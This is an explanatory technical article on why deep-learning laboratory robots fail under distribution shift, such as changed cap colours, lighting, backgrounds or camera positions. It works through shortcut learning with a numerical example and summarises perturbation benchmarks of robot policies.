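# Why deep-learning laboratory robots fail on objects they were not trained on, and how to catch the failures

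## How do laboratory robots use deep learning?

A laboratory robot carries out the physical steps of an experiment, such as dispensing liquids, moving containers between instruments and starting measurements. The containers and small tools it handles (bottles, vials, caps, racks, plates, pipette tips) are called labware. Most of these robots follow programs that people wrote in advance. Some newer ones use deep learning, in which a computer fits a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. The network then recognises the objects on the bench or chooses the robot's movements.

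Automation reached laboratories decades before deep learning did. In 1957 the clinical chemist Leonard Skeggs introduced the AutoAnalyzer, which ran blood samples through a flowing stream and let one technician do 60 tests an hour. The Zymate, a two-foot arm that could pipette, pour and press buttons, followed about twenty years later. According to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*, each later generation still worked like an assembly line, following a fixed sequence in a tightly controlled space.

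In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. "Self-driving" describes this choice of experiments, not the control of the robot arm. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* likewise distinguishes between the robot, which executes the physical tasks, and the optimisation algorithm, which decides what comes next. A laboratory can therefore rely heavily on machine learning while its robot arm replays the same stored movements.

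### Scripted robots

*Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* (Mahajan, 2026) sorts laboratory robots into boxes and arms. The typical box is a liquid handler, an enclosed machine that moves set volumes between tubes and wells thousands of times. Someone has to program it for each task, but the script can then run more or less indefinitely.

*A review on the advances in non-application specific laboratory automation*, by El Hariry, Polomoshnov and colleagues, divides the machines that grip and carry labware into finer categories. Cartesian systems slide along three straight axes, usually inside an enclosure, and mostly accept standard formats such as the well plate, a flat tray with a grid of small wells. SCARA arms add a rotation and also work mainly with plates. Arms with six or seven joints, used singly or in pairs, handle the widest variety of items but are bolted in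 place. Autonomous mobile robots drive between stations using their own sensors. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) used them to link and operate the equipment in a synthesis laboratory.

Any of these machines can run without a neural network. A scripted arm fetches a bottle by moving to a stored position, closing its gripper to a stored width and lifting. The person who loads the rack must make sure the bottle is there. *Leveraging Multi-modal Sensing for Robotic Insertion Tasks in R&D Laboratories* (2023) describes a mobile robotic chemist of this type. Its vials had to be the same size and sit in one specific rack, which the robot moved between fixed holders, and it could not detect the vials themselves.

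A robot that runs a fixed sequence is unaffected by the colour of a cap but very sensitive to position. Nautilus lists a stuck cap and a misplaced tube among the things that break the sequence, and *Rise of the Robochemist* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds spilled liquid and irregularly shaped glassware. Sometimes the robot continues despite the problem. According to *PREVENT* (2025), mobile robotic chemists generally proceed as if the workflow were going to plan, with little feedback to show that, for instance, a vial has fallen.

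Scripts are also hard to change. A small change in equipment or consumables may force substantial reprogramming, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey by the scientist behind two early "robot scientists". *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a mobile-robot workflow on unmodified instruments that took more than a year to develop and debug.

This is one reason laboratories want robots that can learn. Another is the price of automated instruments. Michelle Lee, who runs the robotics start-up Medra AI, told Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000. Of an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 scientific instruments, only a few hundred have automated versions. Lee has a commercial interest in this comparison, because she sells a general-purpose arm that operates the cheaper instruments, but the appeal is clear. An arm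 that works on an ordinary, untidy bench has to find objects, usually with a camera and a neural network.

### From camera image to recorded result

A laboratory robot's control software can use deep learning in two main ways. The first is a perception model, a neural network that turns camera images into descriptions of what is where ("reagent bottle, left side of the rack"). Conventional software then plans the movement. The second is a learned policy. A policy is the part of the software that turns observations into movements, and a learned policy is a neural network that does this. The largest learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA built for laboratory work. Its vision-language model takes in several camera views, the robot's own state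 and an instruction, and a second network converts the result into short runs of continuous movement.

The difference shows up in a simple job, fetching a bottle and pouring from it:

| Step | Scripted robot | Robot with a perception model | Robot with a learned policy or VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Often none | Input to the network | Input to the network |
| Recognition | None; the script presumes the bottle | Neural network | Inside the policy network |
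| Position estimate | Stored coordinates | Geometry, or a neural network | Inside the policy network |
| Movement | Stored movements | Path from a conventional planner | Output of the policy network |
| Recorded result | Instrument reading | Instrument reading, sometimes a network reading a display | Instrument reading, sometimes a network reading a display |

Xu and colleagues ran a version of this chain on a real bench at the University of Notre Dame. A general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a Kinova arm by writing programs for it, and one of its tasks was to pour water to a target mass. To locate a vessel, the model read the vessel's pixel coordinates off a grid laid over a still image from the camera on the arm's wrist. A stored program then used ordinary geometry to convert the pixels into a position on the bench, given the camera's calibration and the arm's pose. A separate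 program moved the arm and rejected any motion faster than 30 degrees per second or outside the joint limits. A balance weighed the water that reached the receiving vessel. In a related task, splitting water between two dishes, the model measured how much water still landed after the pour had stopped and stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, which it later revised to 1.2 grams.

The geometric conversion in the middle of that chain needs no learning, but it doesn't catch recognition errors. If the recognition step picks out the wrong bottle, the conversion gives that bottle's position accurately, the arm goes there, and the balance records a correct mass for the wrong liquid. A silent failure is a mistake like this, after which the robot carries on and records data as usual. Such a mistake may be harder to trace with a learned policy, because recognition and movement happen inside one network,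 which may not produce an intermediate output ("this is bottle A") for a person to check.

Small error rates matter because the robot repeats the chain many times in a workflow. Xu and colleagues calculate that a robot that succeeds at 99% of single operations completes a 20-operation workflow about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Some of the newest systems use neural networks in another way, to develop the robot's procedures. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents work out a new procedure by trial in simulation and on the real robot, but their cycle of reasoning, acting and looking proved too slow for a chemical workflow. Once a procedure works, the system therefore saves it as a script with fixed actions, sensor checks and recovery branches, and calls the agent back only when something departs from the conditions in the script. Xu and colleagues also saved time by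 storing programs. Their robot's first pour took 21 minutes of reasoning and robot time, and the third, to a different target with the cup in a new place, took under nine. Such a robot can have the weaknesses of both learned and scripted systems, since a saved script may still depend on a neural network to find the cup.

### Training data and distribution shift

A learned policy comes from examples. In the most direct method, behaviour cloning, people carry out the task many times and the computer fits a network to what they did. (Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting such demonstrations by teleoperation, with a chemist driving the robot from a distance.) *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which applies the method to chemistry robots, sets it out as follows. The dataset D consists of pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the expert took in it. The policy π has adjustable parameters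 θ, and training looks for the parameters that minimise

average over all (s, a) in D of ‖π(s; θ) − a‖²

that is, the mean squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. A perception model often learns in much the same way, with photographs in place of situations and correct labels in place of actions.

The formula averages only over the situations in the dataset D, so training rewards good imitation in those situations and does not directly control what the network does in others. How often something appears in the data also matters. If one pair in a thousand shows a green bottle, green bottles carry a thousandth of the weight in the average, and a network can do badly on them with hardly any effect on its score. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the objects, colours, lighting and layouts in the data. Cases that resemble it are in-distribution, and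 cases that differ from it in some relevant way are out-of-distribution. A difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use is a distribution shift.

Suppose a laboratory trains a perception model on 5,000 photographs of its own shelf, in which the buffer solution always has a blue cap and the acid a red one. If the photographs covered enough variation in position, a blue-capped bottle a few centimetres from its usual place is in-distribution, and the robot finds it where a scripted arm would miss it. Then the supplier switches the buffer to white caps. The bottle's shape, weight and contents haven't changed, but it is now out-of-distribution for this model. The robot might still identify it from its shape or printed label. It might report that there is no buffer on the shelf and stop, delaying the work by an afternoon. Or it might choose another bottle and pour from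 that. The outcome depends on which cues the network learned to rely on in training. Colour can be a shortcut, which is a cue that works in the training photographs but not in general.

The laboratory would have had little warning. King points out that a network may predict well because it has captured a real causal structure or because it has exploited an accident of its training data, and that tests on data from the same distribution may not tell these apart. A thousand successful pours from blue-capped bottles do not show that the robot can pour from bottles with other caps. The biggest difference between managing learned and scripted robots is that an engineer can read a script and list what it needs to work, but has to find a neural network's requirements by testing because they are not written in readable form.

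Whether something counts as out-of-distribution also depends on the model's training data. Ren and colleagues note that existing vision-language-action models learned mostly from household and tabletop demonstrations, in which pipettes, centrifuges and transparent liquids rarely appear. For a robot running one of those models without further training, an ordinary laboratory bench is already out-of-distribution, even if no supplier has changed its products.

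### How common learned control is in 2026

Nobody seems to have counted the working laboratories whose robots run on learned policies, but scripts and fixed equipment dominate in descriptions of the field. King writes that most laboratory automation "remains fixed and highly structured", with human technicians still loading the plates, replacing the tips and sorting out the faults. Bai and colleagues write that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their builders designed them for. *Pipette* (2026) describes automation in biology in much the same way. Scientific Computing World's *ALBERT paves the way for automation in chemistry* reports that robots in most early deployments stay at a bench, because free-roaming robots would often require the laboratory to be redesigned.

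Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes Recursion, a drug-discovery company whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Standard 1,536-well plates cycle through incubation, treatment and imaging, and the article describes AI analysing the resulting data. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, when a rack jams, the run stops and a graduate student gets an alert.

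Ren and colleagues say people still do almost all of the handling that these systems leave out, such as picking up a beaker, transferring a reagent and watching for a colour change. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (2026) reports that 5% of the laboratories surveyed used AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, in full production. The software company Cenevo ran the survey, which had 113 respondents. Learned control of a robot arm is presumably rarer still, but the survey did not cover it.

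Other industries have moved faster. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a VLA used in live warehouses, where Nomagic says it halved the number of times a person had to step in because of the robot. Learned control can therefore be used outside research, at least for parcels, but roboticists disagree about how soon it will be ready for laboratory work. Lee plans to switch to humanoid robots within three years. When Nautilus asked Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley about the plan, he called it "science fiction" because nobody knows how to replicate human dexterity. Lee then allowed that full human dexterity was more like five to ten years off. Forecasts of slow progress have also been wrong. The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household tasks, including spreading peanut butter and turning a key, and expected some to remain unsolved for a year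 or more. The company Physical Intelligence did them all in three months, with standard cameras and simple grippers.

So far, laboratory robots that use deep learning are mainly research systems. Ren and colleagues evaluated LabVLA in a simulated laboratory. *MATTERIX* (2026), which develops robot skills in simulation and transfers them to a real chemistry bench, reports a 90% success rate in its real-world experiments, which include pouring water into a beaker. That rate is respectable for a demonstration, but in a laboratory that left the robot running overnight, it would mean that one run in ten failed. Because few of these robots are used outside research, the evidence on how they fail comes mostly from simulators and research benches, where researchers choose the objects the robot handles.

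## Why can a change of colour make a trained model fail?

Training only compares a network's answers with the labels. As long as every buffer bottle has a blue cap, a network that finds the buffer by its cap colour scores as well as one that finds it by the bottle's shape. The same is true of robots that learn movements from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning rewards agreement with the demonstrated action, "not the evidence used to predict it" (Liu, Sima and colleagues, *PerturBot*, 2026).

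### A worked example

Take an invented laboratory with two kinds of bottle. Tall bottles always have red labels, squat bottles always have blue ones, and a small model has to tell the two kinds apart. Write colour as c (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape as h (+1 for tall, −1 for squat). Suppose also that colour enters the model at three times the strength of shape, perhaps because the label fills much of the photograph while the outlines differ by only a few rows of pixels. The model multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds the results:

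score = w₁·3c + w₂·h

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that the bottle is tall. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 5 gives 0.993 and a score of −5 gives 0.007.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training bottles. In the training photographs c and h are always equal, so every tall bottle scores 3w₁ + w₂ and every squat one scores −(3w₁ + w₂). The loss therefore depends only on the sum 3w₁ + w₂. A model with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5, which uses only shape, has the same loss as one with w₁ = 5/3 and w₂ = 0, which uses only colour. Both give the correct answer a probability of 0.993 for every training bottle, and their losses would still be equal after training on ten thousand more photographs of the same bottles.

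Since the loss does not settle the balance between the weights, the training procedure does. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes each one, step by step, in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. A small change in w₁ moves the score three times as far as the same change in w₂, because the colour input is three times as large. So w₁ grows three times as fast at every step. However long training runs, w₁ = 3k and w₂ = k for some number k, and

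score = 9k·c + k·h

The factor of three has become a factor of nine, because it acts once on the size of the input and once on the growth of the weight. With k = 0.5 the score is 4.5c + 0.5h, which gives these results:

| Bottle | c | h | Score | Probability of "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, red label (in training) | +1 | +1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Squat, blue label (in training) | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0.007 |
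| Squat, red label | +1 | −1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Tall, blue label | −1 | +1 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Tall, white label | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Squat, white label | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Swapping the label colours makes the model confidently wrong. It classifies the squat bottle with a red label as tall with probability 0.982, almost the confidence it has on its training bottles. With a neutral white label, it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.62. A rule that stops the robot whenever its confidence falls below 0.9 would therefore catch the white label but miss the swapped one. By this logic, a supplier would do less damage by changing the buffer's cap from blue to white than by changing it to the red previously used for acid.

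More training on the same photographs doesn't help. At k = 1, the model calls the squat bottle with a red label tall with probability 0.9997. With a white label, it still gives the right answer a probability of only 0.73.

The example understates the problem by treating white as the midpoint between red and blue. A camera records white as a strong signal in red, green and blue at once, so a real network might confidently group white labels with red or blue ones.

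### Why colour often outweighs shape

The factor of three was an assumption, but there are reasons to expect something like it. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) compares networks that learned to name objects by colour with ones that learned to name them by shape. A network needs only one pixel of a colour to recognise it, but to recognise a shape it has to combine many pixels in the right arrangement.

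*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The experiments varied each property independently in artificial datasets. When two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available cue even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In a version with pictures, enlarging an object increased a standard image network's reliance on it. When every cue predicts the answer perfectly, as in the bottle example, networks can even ignore all but the simplest cue, as *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports.

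Hermann and colleagues found that linear models, which just add up weighted inputs as the bottle model does, were relatively free of this bias. This seems to conflict with the worked example, but the explanation is probably in the data. Their two cues sometimes disagreed, so a single setting of the weights minimised the loss, and the linear models came close to it. The bottle cues never disagree, so the relative size of the inputs determines how much the model relies on each cue.

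A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to remove the shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study datasets in which the false cue holds for 95% of examples. In one, the task is to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and 95% of the low digits are red while 95% of the high ones are blue. They prove that linear networks learn the cue shared by most examples faster, and that this cue keeps the larger influence after training. Their experiments suggest that the same is true of a larger image network.

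### Colour against shape in the maze

The best-known experiment that sets colour against shape used a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward. The agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. The researchers then tested it in mazes that contained only a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent still navigated competently, but it chose the object that matched the original goal's colour over the one that matched its shape.

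A follow-up study complicates the view that this result shows a simple preference for colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made the line disappear in about half of the mazes. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the main comparison, they trained 100 agents on the yellow line with the same procedure, varying only the random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

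Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this change to the way a computer stores colour, not to the agents having learned shape. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either grid. A green line looks exactly like the training target in the green grid but hardly shows up in the red one. On black backgrounds, agents that favoured a green line over a red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and this accounted for a bit over half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

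This explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only one grid contains the target, so the choice of grid could not matter. When offered a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, they still split about evenly, and the researchers say they do not know why. Training also produced rare behaviour: of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

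This is an example of underspecification, in which several different models do equally well on the training data and the loss, and chance differences in training determine which one results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained models in several fields with new random seeds and got the same test scores but different behaviour on unfamiliar data. A robot's good record with white caps therefore applies only to the particular trained network it was using. If the laboratory retrains the network on the same photographs, the new version may handle white caps differently.

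Varied training data helps only if it breaks the link between the false cue and the answer. Langosco and colleagues show this with a second game, in which the agent had to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. The levels varied in almost every other way, but the agent still learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. In Lim and colleagues' datasets, however, the shortcut remained even when 5% of the examples were exceptions, so the proportion of exceptions a network needs seems to depend on the task.

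### Shortcuts in robot policies

Robot policies that take written instructions can also ignore the instructions. If the robot moves the cup to the left in every demonstration in front of a blue cloth, the policy can predict the movement just as accurately from the cloth as from the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers attribute this to each laboratory recording a few tasks with its own cameras and background, which lets a policy identify the task from the scenery.

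They also quantify the effect. Take two sub-datasets with no tasks or camera positions in common. On a scale from 0 (camera position says nothing about the task) to 1 (camera position determines it), the link between the two is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and camera positions within each sub-dataset, measured in bits. If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera position, C = 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, C = 8 and the link falls to a third. The formula presumes that tasks and positions vary independently within a sub-dataset, and that condition matters. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that photographs ten kinds of bottle, each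 with its own cap colour, has added variety without weakening the shortcut.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a pretrained VLA, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The dataset covered two tasks for a real arm, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the cameras, the arm carried out the instructed task in only 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the success rate rose to 75% and the evaluators no longer saw the arm choose its task by camera position.

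The closest published test to a changed cap is by Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. A two-armed robot learned to place a cup on the left or the right as instructed. In training the cup was always green when it belonged on the right and purple when it belonged on the left. In a second version, the purple cup also came with a blue towel in the background. The researchers then swapped the pairings and ran 40 trials per model:

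| False cue | Model | Success, familiar pairing | Success, swapped pairing | Followed the false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Cup colour alone did far less harm than the bottle example would suggest. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about size, since a cup takes up much less of the image than the background. The two models have the same design apart from the vision-language model they start from, but with both cues swapped, one got nearly half of the trials right and the other got none. Each row rests on a single training run, so the exact percentages may not hold up. In the cup-colour test, SmolVLA never followed the colour but still lost 17.5 points. An unfamiliar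 combination can disturb a policy even when no shortcut is involved, and the robot then attempts the right task but does it badly, rather than completing the wrong one.

More demonstrations of the same kind do little to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Liu and colleagues doubled their set from 500 demonstrations to 1,000, and success at placing a named object in a named container rose from 42% to 48%. They also held a distracting object near the camera on the robot's wrist, and it drew the arm away from its target in 68% of trials with the smaller set and 66% with the larger. Their explanation is that, as in the bottle example, the proper evidence in successful demonstrations adds no information about what to do beyond what the shortcut already gives, and recording the same situation again doesn't change that.

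### A new object and a fixed list of answers

A model can also fail on a new object because it has no output that marks an object as new. A standard classifier has a fixed list of classes and divides a total probability of 1 among them. Suppose the list is "vial", "bottle" and "beaker", and someone leaves a pipette-tip box on the bench. The network computes a score for each class, say 4, 1 and 0, and converts the scores into probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. It therefore reports a vial with 94% confidence. This figure means that the box resembles a vial much more than a bottle or a beaker, not that it is 94% likely to be a vial. The two-bottle model has the same defect. A red box that is neither tall nor squat (c = 1, h = 0) scores 4.5, and the model classifies it as a tall bottle with probability 0.989.

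Newer recognition models accept any list of names, but someone still has to supply the list. The models convert the image and each name into lists of numbers and choose the name whose numbers are most similar to the image's. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of six such models on 50,000 photographs, once with the right name on the list and once without it. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers also accepted about as many wrong ones. A threshold high enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct rejected almost nine in ten of the correct ones. Half of the cases in this test were unknown objects, which would be rarer on a tidy bench, and so would the errors. Making the list longer did not help, because the models then confused more of the known objects with each other.

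A learned policy outputs only movements, so it also has no way to signal that an object is missing. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told simulated robots to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup. The robots picked up the soup. When the researchers removed the bottle without replacing it, the robots reached for its usual position and closed their grippers on air.

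### Drift away from the demonstrations

Even a policy that relies on the right cues can fail, because its own movements determine what the camera records next. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a robot that reaches two millimetres too far left takes its next image from two millimetres too far left. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this dependence breaks a basic assumption of statistical learning, that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The expert who gave the demonstrations rarely strayed, so the data contains few examples of how to recover. The robot's next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors compound.

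Suppose a policy makes a mistake at 1% of steps in a 20-step task. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it gets 0.2 steps wrong per run on average. If it never recovers from the first mistake, every later step is wrong too, and the average rises to about 2. Without recovery, the average number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in continuous movement, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert's behaviour is simple and stable. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

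It is less clear how much of the failure in current robots comes from this. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, investigated why robots often do better when they carry out a series of movements before checking the camera again. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. They found that compounding errors did matter, but that the policy's lack of memory mattered more in their tests, because human demonstrators act on what they remember and a policy that receives only the last image or two cannot reproduce that.

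A robot trained only on successful demonstrations can carry on after missing an object, which is a particular problem in a laboratory. In those demonstrations, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper. Liu and colleagues arranged for the gripper to close on nothing, and their standard policy still lifted in 82% of 50 trials, compared with 94% when it was holding the object. If a new cap colour causes a small recognition error, the reach could shift enough for the gripper to miss the bottle. The arm could then lift, carry and "pour" as it did in the demonstrations, and the failure would go undetected unless a balance or some other sensor showed that nothing had been poured.

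### What larger pretrained models change

The models behind recent robots have already trained on huge numbers of images, in which bottles come with caps of every colour, so the worked example should not start with both weights at zero. Suppose pretraining has left the bottle model with a shape weight of 3 and a colour weight of 0. The laboratory then fine-tunes it on the old red and blue bottles until it reaches the same 0.993 on them. The colour weight still grows three times as fast as the shape weight, but the score is now 1.8c + 3.2h. The model gets the squat bottle with the red label right with probability 0.80, and bottles with white labels right with probability 0.96. Pretraining has removed most of the problem. But if the laboratory continues fine-tuning until the probability on the training bottles passes 0.999, colour overtakes shape and the model again classifies the squat bottle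 as tall.

Experiments with robot policies also suggest that pretraining helps but doesn't always prevent a model from learning shortcuts. π0 had trained on large robot datasets before Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it, but it still learned the camera shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues compared several pretrained models in a simulator, where each of two tasks had its own camera angle. When they swapped the angles, π0 and its successor π0.5 did the wrong task in 99% and 100% of trials. The much smaller SmolVLA never did the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of trials. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one that had the best average score on general benchmarks increased its reliance on the shortcut. A laboratory therefore can't choose a robust model by size or general test scores. Chance also affects the result. SmolVLA-V1's rate of shortcut errors averaged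 45% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. These are fairly small open models. The largest systems of 2026 may do better, but the comparison didn't include them.

More data helps only if it contains exceptions to the simple cue, meaning examples where a cue such as colour gives the wrong answer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. In this account, a network moves from a simple cue to a complex one only when the complex cue describes the data so much better that the improvement outweighs the extra complexity. With more data, even a rare exception becomes worth learning. If there are no exceptions, as with the red and blue labels, the complex cue has no advantage, however much data there is. Large pretraining sets help because they contain exceptions, presumably many for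 cap colours but few for the contents of one laboratory's shelf. Pretraining cannot teach a model which of two identical bottles holds the buffer. If the laboratory's own photographs or instructions distinguish them by cap colour, colour is again the only cue, and the printed label would have to replace it.

Large models that answer in words can reply that a requested object is missing, but by default they seldom do. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan robot actions on 6,069 instructions that they should not have carried out, such as a request for an object that was not in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, declining or asking for clarification in 39.0% of cases, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so in 16.5%. Better prompts raised the robot model's figure to 93.6%. The models evidently had most of the ability already,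 so a laboratory that uses one should tell it explicitly that stopping is an acceptable answer.

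## How badly do colour and lighting changes affect learned robots in tests?

Depending on the study, the effect of changing colours or lighting ranges from total failure to no measurable loss. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms that move household objects, and many of those arms are simulated. The usual method is a perturbation test, which changes chosen features of a scene and measures how far the success rate falls.

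### An early benchmark

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 20 simulated tasks, such as putting a wine bottle in a rack. It varied 14 features of the scenes, including the colour, texture and size of the objects, the table, the light, the camera position and the presence of unrelated objects. Four of the models learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with none of these changes. Two of the four used only ordinary camera images, and the other two, PerAct and RVT, also used depth measurements to represent the scene in three dimensions. The fifth model, VoxPoser, had no training on the tasks and relied on large pretrained models to plan its movements. Each model attempted each task 25 times under each change that applied to that task.

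Single changes cut success by 30 to 50%, and all the changes together cut it by at least 75%. Unrelated objects, a new colour on the target object and coloured light did the most harm. These percentages are relative to scores that were already low. PerAct's success rate fell from about 34.5% in unchanged scenes to 6.4% with everything changed, a loss of 28 percentage points but a relative fall of 81%. Part of that loss probably occurred because the altered scenes were harder in themselves, not just unfamiliar, since PerAct still reached only about 27.5% when it was trained on scenes with all the changes switched on.

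Some of the tests were repeated with PerAct on a real Franka Panda arm, using four tasks and 3D-printed objects. Printing the object the arm had to handle in a new colour cut success by 82.6%, while printing it in a new size did not reduce success. The recoloured object had the same shape, but the model often failed to find a suitable grip. This was a small experiment, with five demonstrations per task, two alternative colours, and three runs of ten attempts.

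PerAct had learned to interpret scenes from the demonstrations alone, and Pumacay and colleagues think this is why it had trouble with new colours. VoxPoser's results fit that explanation. It did well on only two tasks, but the changes made little difference on those two. When it pushed a block to a target, its average score under the changes was within about 3% of its score in the unchanged scene.

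### Lighting and backgrounds in later models

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs, some of them variants of the same model, on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Their lighting changes varied the brightness, direction, colour and shadows. The cost ranged from 6 percentage points for one model to 72 for another. Four of the ten show the pattern (success in %):

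| Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Camera position | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 | 43.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method. Lighting changes lowered its success rate by 11 points when it had a wrist camera and by 27 when it did not. The wrist camera is close to the object, so changes in the room's light alter its picture less. To check that the wrist camera explained the difference, Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera and left only the wrist view. Three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials. With both views black, success fell almost to zero.

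Moving the camera or the arm's starting position did far more harm than changing the light, at least for the stronger models. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes this as the usual finding across such benchmarks. Overall scores have risen. The best unmodified model in Fei and colleagues' tests scored 69.6% across all the changes. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. But the changes still lower success rates. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that succeeded in 96.75% of the standard LIBERO trials fell to 80.03% on the 10,030 altered versions.

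LIBERO scores may flatter a model, because training and testing usually take place in the same simulator. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, avoided this by testing policies that had learned from DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots, in a realistic simulator. They used two simple tasks to measure the effect of individual changes: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The success rates (in %) were:

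| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Strong shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| New table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

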